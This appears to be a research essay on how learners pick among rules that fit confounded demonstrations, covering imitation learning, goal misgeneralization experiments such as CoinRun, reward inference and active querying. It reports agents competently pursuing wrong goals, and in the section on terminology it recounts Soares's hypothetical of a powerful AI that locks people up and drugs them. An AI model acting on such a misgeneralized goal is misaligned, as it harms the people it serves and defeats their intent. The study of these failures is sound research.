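1. Demonstrations usually fit several rules.
2. The learner's bias picks one of these rules.
3. The bias need not favour the rule that the demonstrator meant.
4. Neural networks that learn by imitation have biases comparable to those of symbolic learners.
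5. The rule that a network picks acts as a goal in new situations.

The robot's table is enough to establish the first three claims. Seven rules fit the recordings, each bias selects among them, and several biases favor `rightmost` as much as `coin`. The last two claims are about trained networks, so they need experiments.

### Do networks choose the way symbolic learners do?

The fourth premise could mean only that networks, like symbolic learners, choose among the rules that fit the demonstrations for reasons unrelated to what the demonstrator wanted. It could also mean that networks choose the same rules as symbolic learners, which is false in general. For example, parity rules are short to write but hard for networks to learn. On abstract reasoning puzzles, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) found that explicit programs and direct neural predictions tend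 to solve different problems.

The best test would give a symbolic learner and a neural imitator the same confounded demonstrations of an agent at work. No such study seems to exist. The nearest, *When Is Program Structure Required?* (Du, 2026), uses text instead of actions. The learner sees pairs of strings and has to find replacement rules that turn the first string of each pair into the second.

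One of Du's hidden programs replaces "ex" with "azw" and then "wa" with "y". It turns "dzexa" into "dzazwa" and then into "dzazy". The single rule "replace exa with azy" gives the same result, and it also fits the other four examples. Du then adds a sixth example in one of two versions. One version turns "iiiexa" into "iiiazy", which still fits the single rule. The other turns "wbawex" into "wbayzw", which doesn't fit because "wbawex" doesn't contain "exa".

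Du built 120 pairs of tasks like this and gave them to two small language models and to a symbolic program that tries shorter solutions first. Du also tested each answer on two new examples, including one that every one-rule shortcut gets wrong. The table gives the number of successes out of 120.

| Learner | Shortcut fits: examples reproduced | Shortcut fits: new pair right | Shortcut excluded: examples reproduced | Shortcut excluded: new pair right |
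|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic search | 120 | 0 | 95 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 52 | 0 | 15 | 14 |

When a shortcut fitted, the symbolic program always took it, and the language models usually did too if they found any answer. Of Qwen's 67 successful answers, 60 had the pattern of errors that a shortcut produces, as did 49 of Olmo's 52. When no shortcut fitted, the symbolic program ran out of time on 25 tasks, while the models failed on more than 100. The three learners made similar choices but differed greatly in their ability to find a longer rule. Because the models wrote their answers as programs, the experiment doesn't show what a network would do as a policy.

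Silver and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on recorded actions in six grid games, where each move is a click on one cell. The symbolic learner generates feature detectors such as "the cell to the right of the click is empty", starting with the simplest, and uses a decision-tree learner to combine them into rules. It scores each rule by simplicity and fit to the demonstrations, keeps the 25 best, and chooses each move by their vote. Five or fewer demonstrations could be enough for it to win every new instance of all six games. A standard convolutional network won every training instance but mostly failed on new ones.

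The researchers also gave a network the first 10,000 of the symbolic learner's detectors. The table shows the share of new instances each learner won.

| Learner | Nim | Checkmate Tactic | Chase | Stop the Fall | Reach for the Star | Fence In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic learner | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same, without the simplicity preference | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
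| Network with the same detectors | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Same network, with a penalty for using many detectors | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given the same vocabulary and demonstrations, the learners generalized very differently. But nobody had deliberately confounded the demonstrations, and the designers had chosen a vocabulary that suited the games. The symbolic learner's success is therefore not evidence that it would prefer `coin` to `rightmost`.

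More recent work suggests that differences in inputs and rewards explain much of the gap in generalization between programs and networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) revisits experiments in which programs had generalized better than networks. In one set of grid tasks, the programs could sense only the neighbouring cells, while a network that saw the whole grid had failed on larger grids. The researchers gave a simple network only the neighbouring cells and its own last action. After training on grids at most 12 cells wide, it solved four of the five tasks perfectly on grids 100 cells wide, where the programs had solved two.

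In a racing game, earlier networks had crashed on every unfamiliar track. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks simply drove too fast, so they reduced the reward for speed. Of the networks that then learned to complete their training track, between 69% and 100% also completed each unfamiliar track, depending on the track. These agents learned from reward, so the results don't transfer directly to imitation. Still, narrowing a network's inputs has much the same effect as removing `rightmost` from the robot's vocabulary. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) treats when symbolic structure helps with unfamiliar situations as an open research question.

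A network's inputs can also make the intended rule impossible to learn, as the missing word `coin` did for the robot. A self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to at an intersection. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) that neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove the resulting error.

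### More information, worse imitation

Neural imitators can learn a spurious rule even when the recordings contain a few exceptions to it. De Haan and colleagues describe a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on.

Some made-up numbers show why this mistake is hard to notice. Suppose the driver brakes once in 1,000 frames, for 50 frames, and the light shows what the driver did one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99.8% of the time. When the network drives, however, nobody else presses the brake, so the light stays off and the car never brakes.

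De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations but gave only some of them the previous action as input. The networks with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the other networks but scored lower when they played.

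An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues had a similar result. A network that was given the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that wasn't. On the road, it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this problem because the expert is driving in them.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the robot's list of candidate rules, with one candidate for each set of inputs that might influence the expert. They trained one network to act under any of these candidates by hiding random subsets of its inputs. Then they let it play with different subsets hidden and favoured the candidates that earned more reward. On the two control tasks, this identified the right variables within tens of episodes. The choice between candidates depended on the rewards, which the demonstrations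 did not contain. Asking the expert about situations where the candidates disagreed also helped on the control tasks, but not on the Atari games.

Roboticists are still working on the problem. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee when the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and it will still grasp the cup in every training scene. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds input selection into a transformer that controls a robot. The image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, too many to try every subset. The policy succeeded only 2% of the time when it received all of its inputs, although this may be partly because it hadn't trained under that condition.

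These cases are good evidence that neural imitators learn spurious rules. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a car that never brakes isn't competently pursuing any goal.

### Networks without a single rule

Unlike a logic program, which is itself a rule, a network is a large set of weights, and its behaviour may not match any rule short enough to write down. In that case, it would be a mistake to ask which rule the network learned.

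Some experiments support this objection. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) tested a network that infers a transformation from examples in its input. On three families of tasks, it was 100% accurate on cases like those in training, but only 0%, 0% and 13% accurate on cases outside that range. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a language model was given a record of how a simulated system changed and wrote code to explain it. The code correctly predicted 43% of the test cases outside the training range, while a small network trained on the same record predicted none.

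A network with zero accuracy may have broken down, or it may be consistently following a wrong rule, like a robot that takes the stone every time. Researchers have to look at the wrong answers to find out which. Writing the rule as explicit code doesn't guarantee that it is the right one either. A larger model wrote code that reproduced about 90% of the recorded changes, but it did no better on new cases.

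Other agents behave coherently, but their behavior falls between two simple rules. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protect against the monsters and are worthless once the monsters are gone. Each training episode ended after 25 steps, usually with monsters still around. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it didn't ignore the apples. Neither "always prefer shields" nor "prefer shields while there are monsters" describes the agent's behavior exactly.

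A symbolic learner can end up in the same position if it lets several rules vote, as Silver and colleagues' learner does. Suppose each of the robot's seven rules gets one vote, split equally if the rule permits both objects or neither. An object with *m* of the three features satisfies 2^*m* − 1 rules, so the robot takes whichever object has more of the features. It takes a yellow coin on the left over a grey stone on the right, but a yellow stone on the right over a brown coin on the left. None of the seven rules alone leads to the same choices on every table.

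The robot's policy can still be described, and the description predicts when it will take a stone. That is enough for the argument, even if the network doesn't store a rule in readable form. The objection does limit how useful a list of candidate rules can be, because a network's behavior may not match any rule on the list.

### When a rule acts as a goal

Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that a system's behaviour fit a goal, not that the system have an inner one. Their sphere-visiting agent, which followed a bad guide, meets this definition. The correct order for visiting the spheres changed from episode to episode, and the agent could see its past rewards and penalties. In training, its expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

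Following the partner was therefore confounded with visiting the spheres in the right order. When the new partner chose the worst possible order, the agent scored far worse than a random policy, even though its input included the penalties. An agent that did nothing would usually have scored about zero, so the agent's competence at following made the outcome worse.

This agent learned from reward, and it discovered that imitating its partner earned more of it. The same paper gives an example that uses only demonstrations. The researchers showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten dialogues in which an assistant evaluates expressions such as "x + y − 3". Every expression had two unknowns, and the assistant asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering.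 The ten dialogues were consistent with both "ask for the unknown values" and "ask at least one question first".

The evidence for the fifth premise is therefore patchy. The clearest cases of agents skilfully pursuing a wrong goal, including CoinRun, come from training on reward, while many failures of imitators are more like the car that never brakes. Language models trained on demonstrations provide some of the missing evidence. Gopher's habit is a modest example, and the models that extended a preference about cheese to art and transport showed something closer to a general goal.

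The training objective may also affect which goal an agent learns. Suppose that one training table in 1,000 has the coin on the left. An agent that always takes the rightmost object loses only 0.1% of its average reward, so training that comes close to the maximum may still produce this agent. But the agent gets nothing on that one table, so a method that minimises the largest shortfall on any table would rule it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximises the average but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected shortfall. In grid worlds, existing methods that aim to minimise this shortfall were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy that does so. They also need a reward and some situations that separate the goals, which a set of confounded recordings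 doesn't provide.

### Is "misgeneralization" the right word?

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares (2023) objects to the term. He imagines two AI systems that tell jokes and buy flowers in training and seem to want people to be happy. One has a concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough, it locks people up and drugs them. The other has several drives, such as acquiring energy and memory, that happened to balance out into pleasant behaviour in training, though it never aimed at happiness. That balance breaks when the system becomes more capable.

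Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, especially the one with several drives, because it suggests the system had the intended concept and extended it badly. He compares this to evolution, which selected primates for reproductive fitness. Humans who use condoms aren't misapplying a concept of fitness, because that concept never drove them. He also worries that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of skill that smarter systems will overcome, when a system may understand perfectly well what people mean by happiness and still not pursue it.

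One commenter on the post replies that "generalization" is a neutral word for whatever connects training to later behaviour, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's judgement. Another says that the goal is one that observers ascribe to a system to describe its behaviour. Shah and colleagues also use "goal" this way, so the objection does not undermine their definition. A researcher whose earlier paper defined goal misgeneralization would call the system with the wrong concept a case of misspecification, because it still does well on its training objective.

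A robot that learned `rightmost` has one wrong rule, and replacing that rule would fix it. A robot that acts on a vote among seven rules is closer to Soares's system with several drives, and no single condition causes its mistakes. Inductive logic programming mostly studies learners that return one hypothesis, so its results apply more directly to the robot with one wrong rule.

### What a person does and what a person wants

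A learner that only copies behaviour doesn't need to know the reasons for it, but one that should outperform its teacher does. Suppose a person takes light coins and leaves dark ones, which are hard to see on a dark table. If the person wants only light coins, a robot with better vision should leave the dark ones too, but if the person overlooked the dark ones, the robot should take them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle such questions. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. They assume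 that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further demonstrations can't help.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three degenerate pairs of planner and reward function. In the table, *p*_g is the greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and *R*_π gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

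| Pair | How the planner chooses | What it would mean for someone who takes coins |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*_π, 0) | outputs π whatever the reward | The person wants nothing and takes coins automatically. |
| (*p*_g, *R*_π) | takes the action with the highest reward | The person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. |
| (−*p*_g, −*R*_π) | takes the action with the lowest reward | The person hates everything they do and always makes the worst choice. |

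The planner *p*_π outputs π by definition. The greedy planner outputs π because *R*_π gives a reward of 1 only to the person's own action. The last pair uses the negative of a planner, defined by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so −*p*_g(−*R*_π) = *p*_g(*R*_π) = π.

A preference for short descriptions doesn't exclude these pairs. Applying the planner to the reward function produces π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A short program can also turn π into any of the three pairs. If converting in either direction adds at most 100 bits, all three pairs are within 200 bits of the shortest compatible pair, even if the shortest program for π is a million bits long.

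Flipping both signs turns any compatible pair (*p*, *R*) into another, (−*p*, −*R*), of almost the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible person who wants coins from a perverse one who wants to avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a realistic pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it would have to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. A realistic planner would include details like those from one experiment, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the pair contains judgements that the policy doesn't determine. Like other claims about simplicity, the result depends on the language, and it covers only languages in which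 the conversions are short.

A wrong guess about the reward can be expensive. Let V_*R*(σ) be the total reward that the robot's policy σ earns under *R*, and let its regret be the difference between this and the best possible total. Reversing the sign of the reward reverses the sign of every total, so

Regret(σ, *R*) + Regret(σ, −*R*) = max V_*R* − min V_*R*.

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy under *R*. So whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half that under at least one of *R* and −*R*, and the person's behaviour alone can't rule out either one.

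### Which ambiguities more data can remove

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, already knew that behaviour doesn't fully identify a reward. In 2016 Amin and Singh distinguished two reasons for this. Armstrong and Mindermann added a third, which is that the planner that turns the reward into behaviour is also unknown.

| Source of ambiguity | Example | Does more observation help? |
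|---|---|---|
| Scale | Doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged. | No, but the ambiguity is harmless. |
| Too few situations | Two flight bookings fit both a traveller who dislikes night flights and one who likes them. | Yes, if the new situations separate the candidates. |
| Unknown planner | The person may dislike dark coins or may overlook them. | Not necessarily, even with the whole policy known. |

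The choice between `coin` and `rightmost` belongs in the middle row, since one table with the coin on the left would settle it. But a large dataset can still lack the situations needed to settle such a choice. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which people compared pairs of recorded movements and a program inferred a reward from their preferences. The program could learn a spurious reward even from many comparisons.

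Most methods assume a form for the unknown planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, in which people usually choose the better option but make random mistakes. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If someone who wanted dark coins would take each one with probability 90%, the chance of leaving ten in a row would be one in ten billion. A program that assumes random mistakes would therefore infer that the person doesn't want dark coins, even if the person left them because of poor light.

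Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak. They call for normative assumptions, which state what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these. For example, a designer might decide that if the person is surprised when someone points out a dark coin, leaving it was a mistake. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions.

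Researchers who infer a network's goal from its behaviour have the same problem. The robot that takes the stone may be pursuing the rightmost object competently, or it may be pursuing coins and be bad at recognizing them. In their examples, Shah and colleagues avoid the degenerate answers by requiring a non-trivial task at which the system does almost as well as possible. This requirement is an assumption about the planner, and it favours explanations in which the system is competent.

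Either explanation predicts what the robot will do next. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, points out that when two theories always make the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability. The explanations predict different behavior once somebody improves the planner. With better object recognition, a robot that wants coins stops taking stones, while a robot that wants the rightmost object keeps behaving as before.

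## Examples that tell the candidate rules apart

One table with the coin on the left would show whether the rule is `coin` or `rightmost`, regardless of which one the robot favors. A learner can ask for such an example only if it keeps track of which rules are still possible.

### Keeping every rule that fits

In 1977 Tom Mitchell proposed a learner that keeps all the fitting rules, called the version space, instead of choosing one. It stores them as two boundaries, the most specific rules that fit and the most general ones. For the robot, the specific boundary is the three-condition rule, and the general boundary consists of the three one-condition rules. Every rule between the boundaries also fits, so the learner doesn't need to list it. With ten confounded features, 11 boundary rules represent all 1,023 fitting rules.

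Each new example can move the boundaries closer together. When the person takes an object, the learner broadens its most specific rules just enough to cover the object and discards any general rule that does not cover it. When the person leaves an object, the learner narrows its most general rules just enough to exclude the object and discards any specific rule that covers it.

In an example from *A unifying framework for concept-learning algorithms* (De Raedt and Bruynooghe, 1992), a learner has seen that a red square and a blue rectangle belong to a concept and that an orange circle and a pink triangle do not. Its language puts red, blue and white in one colour group and orange and pink in another. The most specific rule that fits is "four-sided and from the red group". The two most general rules are "four-sided, any colour" and "any shape from the red group". A fourth rule, "polygon from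 the red group", falls between the most specific rule and the second of these. All four rules cover a white trapezoid and none covers an orange ellipse, so the learner can classify both. Only "four-sided, any colour" covers an orange square, so the learner has to ask whether it belongs to the concept.

The robot can act in the same way. It takes a yellow coin at the right-hand end, leaves a grey stone on the left, and asks about the other six kinds of object. If the intended rule is among the candidates and the person's choices contain no mistakes, the robot never acts wrongly.

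### Three test objects

Three questions are enough to identify the person's rule. Each test object lacks exactly one of the confounded features:

| Test object | If the person takes it | If the person leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow stone, right-hand end | the rule doesn't require `coin` | the rule requires `coin` |
| Brown coin, right-hand end | the rule doesn't require `yellow` | the rule requires `yellow` |
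| Yellow coin, left-hand end | the rule doesn't require `rightmost` | the rule requires `rightmost` |

Someone who wants coins leaves the stone and takes both coins, and only the coin rule fits those answers. Each of the other six rules would produce a different pattern. Taking all three objects would mean that the rule has no conditions, but the recordings already exclude this because some objects were left behind. More recordings with a yellow coin on the right, however many, would not eliminate any of the seven rules.

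No method can guarantee success with fewer questions, because *q* yes-or-no questions have at most 2^*q* patterns of answers. Telling |*H*| rules apart therefore takes at least log₂ |*H*| questions in the worst case. For seven rules this is 2.8, so three questions are needed. With ten confounded features, ten test objects of the same kind separate all 1,023 rules.

The number of questions the robot needs depends on which objects it asks about. Suppose the person's rule has all three conditions, and the robot asks about each unclear object it comes across. If the first three objects have one feature each and the next three have two each, every refusal removes only one rule, and the robot needs six questions. With ten features, it could need 1,022.

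Listing the candidates is impractical when they are whole programs. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) describes a way to find useful questions without a list:

1. The learner picks a program that fits the examples. It asks a solver for a second program that also fits, together with an input on which the two differ. This is a distinguishing input.
2. The user, or some other source of correct answers, labels that input.
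3. The label rules out at least one of the two programs. The learner repeats the process until the solver finds no second program.

Researchers have used this method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does, a task where checking a candidate program against a full specification is difficult. The learner needs that check only once, for the last remaining candidate.

### Near misses and the cost of teaching

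A yellow stone that the person leaves at the right-hand end is a near miss, a negative example that fails in only one respect. Patrick Winston introduced the idea in his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* explains it with arches built from blocks. If the upright blocks don't support the top one, the structure is not an arch, so support must be essential. The lecturer contrasts learning this in a single step with learning from 10,000 trials. The robot learns much less from a grey stone on the left, because the stone lacks all three features and the person could have left it for any one of them.

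Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how many examples a helpful teacher needs. The teacher knows the rule and must choose examples that leave no other rule in the class standing. The teaching dimension is the number needed for the hardest rule in the class:

td(*C*) = max over *c* in *C* of min |*T*|,

where *T* ranges over the sets of labelled examples that fit *c* and nothing else in *C*.

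For a conjunction that uses *r* out of *n* features, the teacher needs min(*r* + 1, *n*) examples. One positive example has only the *r* required features, which shows that the rule requires nothing else. Then *r* near misses, each lacking a different required feature, show that every condition is necessary. With only *r* − 1 negative examples, a rule with at most *r* − 1 conditions would also fit, because it could exclude each negative example by including one required feature that the example lacks. If the rule uses every feature, the teacher can omit the positive example.

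To teach the coin rule, the person needs to take a brown coin on the left and leave an object that is not a coin. The recordings already contain the second example, so one new example is enough. The robot may need to ask three questions because it doesn't know the rule in advance. Goldman and Kearns prove that a learner must ask at least as many questions as the teaching dimension.

Teaching a rule can take far fewer examples than finding it by asking questions. Suppose the person takes whatever lies inside some rectangle on a table marked with a 100-by-100 grid. There are about 25 million possible rectangles, so a learner needs at least 25 yes-or-no questions in the worst case. A teacher needs only six examples: two opposite corners of the rectangle and one square just outside each edge.

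Other classes are hard even for a teacher. One contains the rule "take every coin" and 100 rivals of the form "take every coin except those from year *y*". The logarithmic bound for these 101 rules is seven questions. But if the person wants every coin, each coin they take excludes only one rival, so the teacher has to show one from each of the 100 years. This is the worst case, since a teacher never needs more examples than there are rival rules. Without "take every coin" in the class, the teacher could identify any of the remaining rules by showing one refused coin.

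Richer languages can make teaching impractical. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that the number of examples needed to teach a moderate-size formula built from "and" and "or" can grow exponentially with the number of features. Finding the smallest teaching set is also NP-hard in general, but repeatedly choosing the example that excludes the most remaining rules gives a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

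### When all the candidates are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the learner can express the intended rule. Suppose the person wants money, including banknotes, but no banknote appeared in the recordings. After the three test objects, only the coin rule remains, so the robot leaves every banknote on the table without asking.

As with the missing word `coin`, the robot gets a warning only if someone happens to test the right object, here a banknote.

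A mistaken answer can also remove the intended rule from the candidates. If the person absent-mindedly leaves the brown coin, the robot permanently discards the coin rule. Asking each question several times protects against occasional slips but not a mistake the person makes every time.

### CoinRun

A neural network has no list of candidate rules, but its trainers can still include situations that tell such rules apart. The best-known test of this used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore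 earned the same reward throughout training.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so they did not ignore it completely.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000) greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers tried no smaller non-zero share. A symbolic learner choosing only between "go to the coin" and "go to the end" would have needed one such level.

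Moving the coin showed that the agent had a wrong goal but not which one, because "go right" and "go to the wall" both fitted its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

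In another of their tests, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner did not fully solve this, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

A third test separated colour from shape. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Brown and Young's agents, in contrast, generally relied more on shape than on colour. A bias found in one set-up may therefore be absent in another.

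A language model can sometimes suggest a test that tells the candidate rules apart. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo recordings of an agent in the cheese maze and asked how its training might fail. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the recordings could not show whether the agent was pursuing the cheese or its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had the model compare pairs of attempts, and trained a reward function on its preferences.

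The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. It did better on unfamiliar mazes for seven of the ten region sizes tested and about as well for the other three. It did not improve when the cheese had been in a single fixed place, because going to the cheese and going to the corner were still the same behaviour in those mazes, so even a correct reward would be the same for both.

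### Searching for levels where the agent does badly

If situations that separate the candidate rules are rare, a training method can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses this approach for agents that learn from reward. A level is one configuration of the environment, and a policy's regret on a level is again how far its return falls short of the best possible return, here measured under the true goal.

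A proxy goal is a goal that the agent might learn instead of the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C*-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy has a regret greater than *C* under the true goal. In training, a share α of the levels is *C*-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger share β is *C*-distinguishing.

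Standard training is meant to maximize average return, but in practice it stops at some policy within a margin ε of the maximum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε. A policy that is optimal for the proxy on every level and has regret above *C* on the distinguishing levels loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is within the margin, so training may return it. In deployment, it loses more than β*C* on average. With α = 0.005, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.8, the average loss is at most 0.005 in training but more than 0.72 in deployment.

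Minimax regret instead trains the policy to keep its regret low on levels that an adversary chooses to make that regret as high as possible. In this setting the policy can see which level it is on, so some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy whose regret is at most ε on every level also has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix, whatever the values of α and β.

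The researchers compared practical versions of the two approaches in small grid worlds. Standard training on a fixed mix of levels needed about 10% of the levels to be distinguishing ones in a maze where the cheese was usually in a corner, and about 1% in a maze where it was usually on a dish. The adversarial methods estimate regret and train more often on levels where the estimate is high. In the corner maze, all of them worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. The most advanced one worked at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when an algorithm supplied the exact maximum return for each level.

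The practical methods had two main weaknesses:

- **They have to find the levels first.** One method can only replay levels that it has already drawn from the training mix, so it fails when distinguishing levels are too rare. Another also edits levels, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, it could prevent the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.
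- **They have to estimate regret.** Without the exact maximum, the methods used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level. This worked badly in a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests. Distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests, so the agent seldom achieved a high return there by chance and its regret looked too small. With these estimates, the level-editing method did worse than standard training.

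Both theory and experiments also assume that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels.

### When ten samples agree

Users of a language model can't inspect its version space either, but they can ask it the same question several times. Some code-generation tools do this to detect unclear instructions. They generate several programs, run them on the same inputs, and ask the user a clarifying question only if the outputs differ.

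*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tests whether unclear instructions lead a model to write different programs for the same task. It uses versions of 378 short Python tasks from the benchmark MBPP+ that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which newer models have since overtaken. When a model wrote ten programs per task, all ten behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs for 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 programs, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

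The shared interpretation was often wrong. All ten programs agreed but failed the benchmark's tests on 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with roughly one in ten of the original tasks. One original task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. The generated programs consistently returned the largest number, but the tests expected the largest integer. The list 3, 7.5, "x" is a distinguishing input because the first reading gives 7.5 and the second gives 3. A tool that compares only the generated programs will not identify it as one, because they all return 7.5.

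In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, the tool returned a wrong program without asking a question on 11% to 49.7% of the unclear tasks, depending on the benchmark. Questions did help when the sampled programs differed. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, they raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. One reason for the remaining gap is that the tool asks only about differences between the samples, so if two programs share a basic misunderstanding and differ on empty lists, it asks about empty lists.

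Taking more samples only partly solves the problem. If a model gives a different interpretation with probability ε, the chance that none of *k* independent samples contains one is (1 − ε)^*k*. Ten matching samples therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that ε is below about 26%. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 samples. For the 378 tasks, Richter and Papadakis put the cost of 300 samples each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at over $391, compared with $13 for ten each.

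Agreement among a model's samples is weak evidence that a task is unambiguous, because the samples may all come from the same bias. Ten copies of a robot that prefers `rightmost` would all take the stone, and even 300 matching samples would reflect the model's habits rather than the instructions. Agreement among all seven of the robot's candidate rules is stronger evidence because those rules cover every possible reading of the demonstrations within its language. The flaws in this study were mostly artificial, so the rates for real users' instructions may differ.

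### Asking a question or choosing a better bias

If the learner can ask a question, the value of asking depends on how good its bias already is. Suppose again that a ranking learned from other people's tasks favours `coin` over `rightmost` and is wrong for 10% of people. Asking the person about one yellow coin on the left always settles this choice, so it is worthwhile if asking is less than a tenth as bad as making an error. If the ranking were wrong for only 0.1% of people, asking would have to be less than a thousandth as bad as an error.

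A bias can also reduce the number of questions. In *How Much Can Experimental Cost Be Reduced in Active Learning*, Hocquette and Muggleton study this in a Bayesian setting, where a learner of agent strategies chooses its own experiments. For the robot, suppose again that each extra condition makes a rule eight times less probable. Asking about the three test objects then takes 2.7 questions on average, because the third is sometimes unnecessary. If the robot instead starts with objects that have only one of the features, it tests the most probable rules first and needs 2.35 questions on average, but it may need six if the person's rule has several conditions.

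Restricting the language saves far more questions. With ten features, ten questions are enough if the robot considers only conjunctions. If it considers every possible rule based on those features, it needs a question for each kind of object missing from the recordings, or 1,022 in total. However, a robot restricted to conjunctions may never detect its error if the person's rule isn't one.

Finding a separating example can be easy once somebody suspects a problem. If a coin lies on the left on one table in 1,000, capturing such a table takes about 1,000 ordinary recordings on average, whereas moving a coin by hand takes seconds. But someone has to think of moving it, and camera images contain many features that nobody has named, such as a shadow or the pattern of the tablecloth. A bias affects how a network treats all of these features.

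Some separating examples are dangerous to arrange, such as a car's response to a child running into the road, though a simulator may provide a substitute. Others don't exist yet. For instance, no emerald examined today can separate "green" from "grue", so until tomorrow a learner can rely only on its bias to choose between them.
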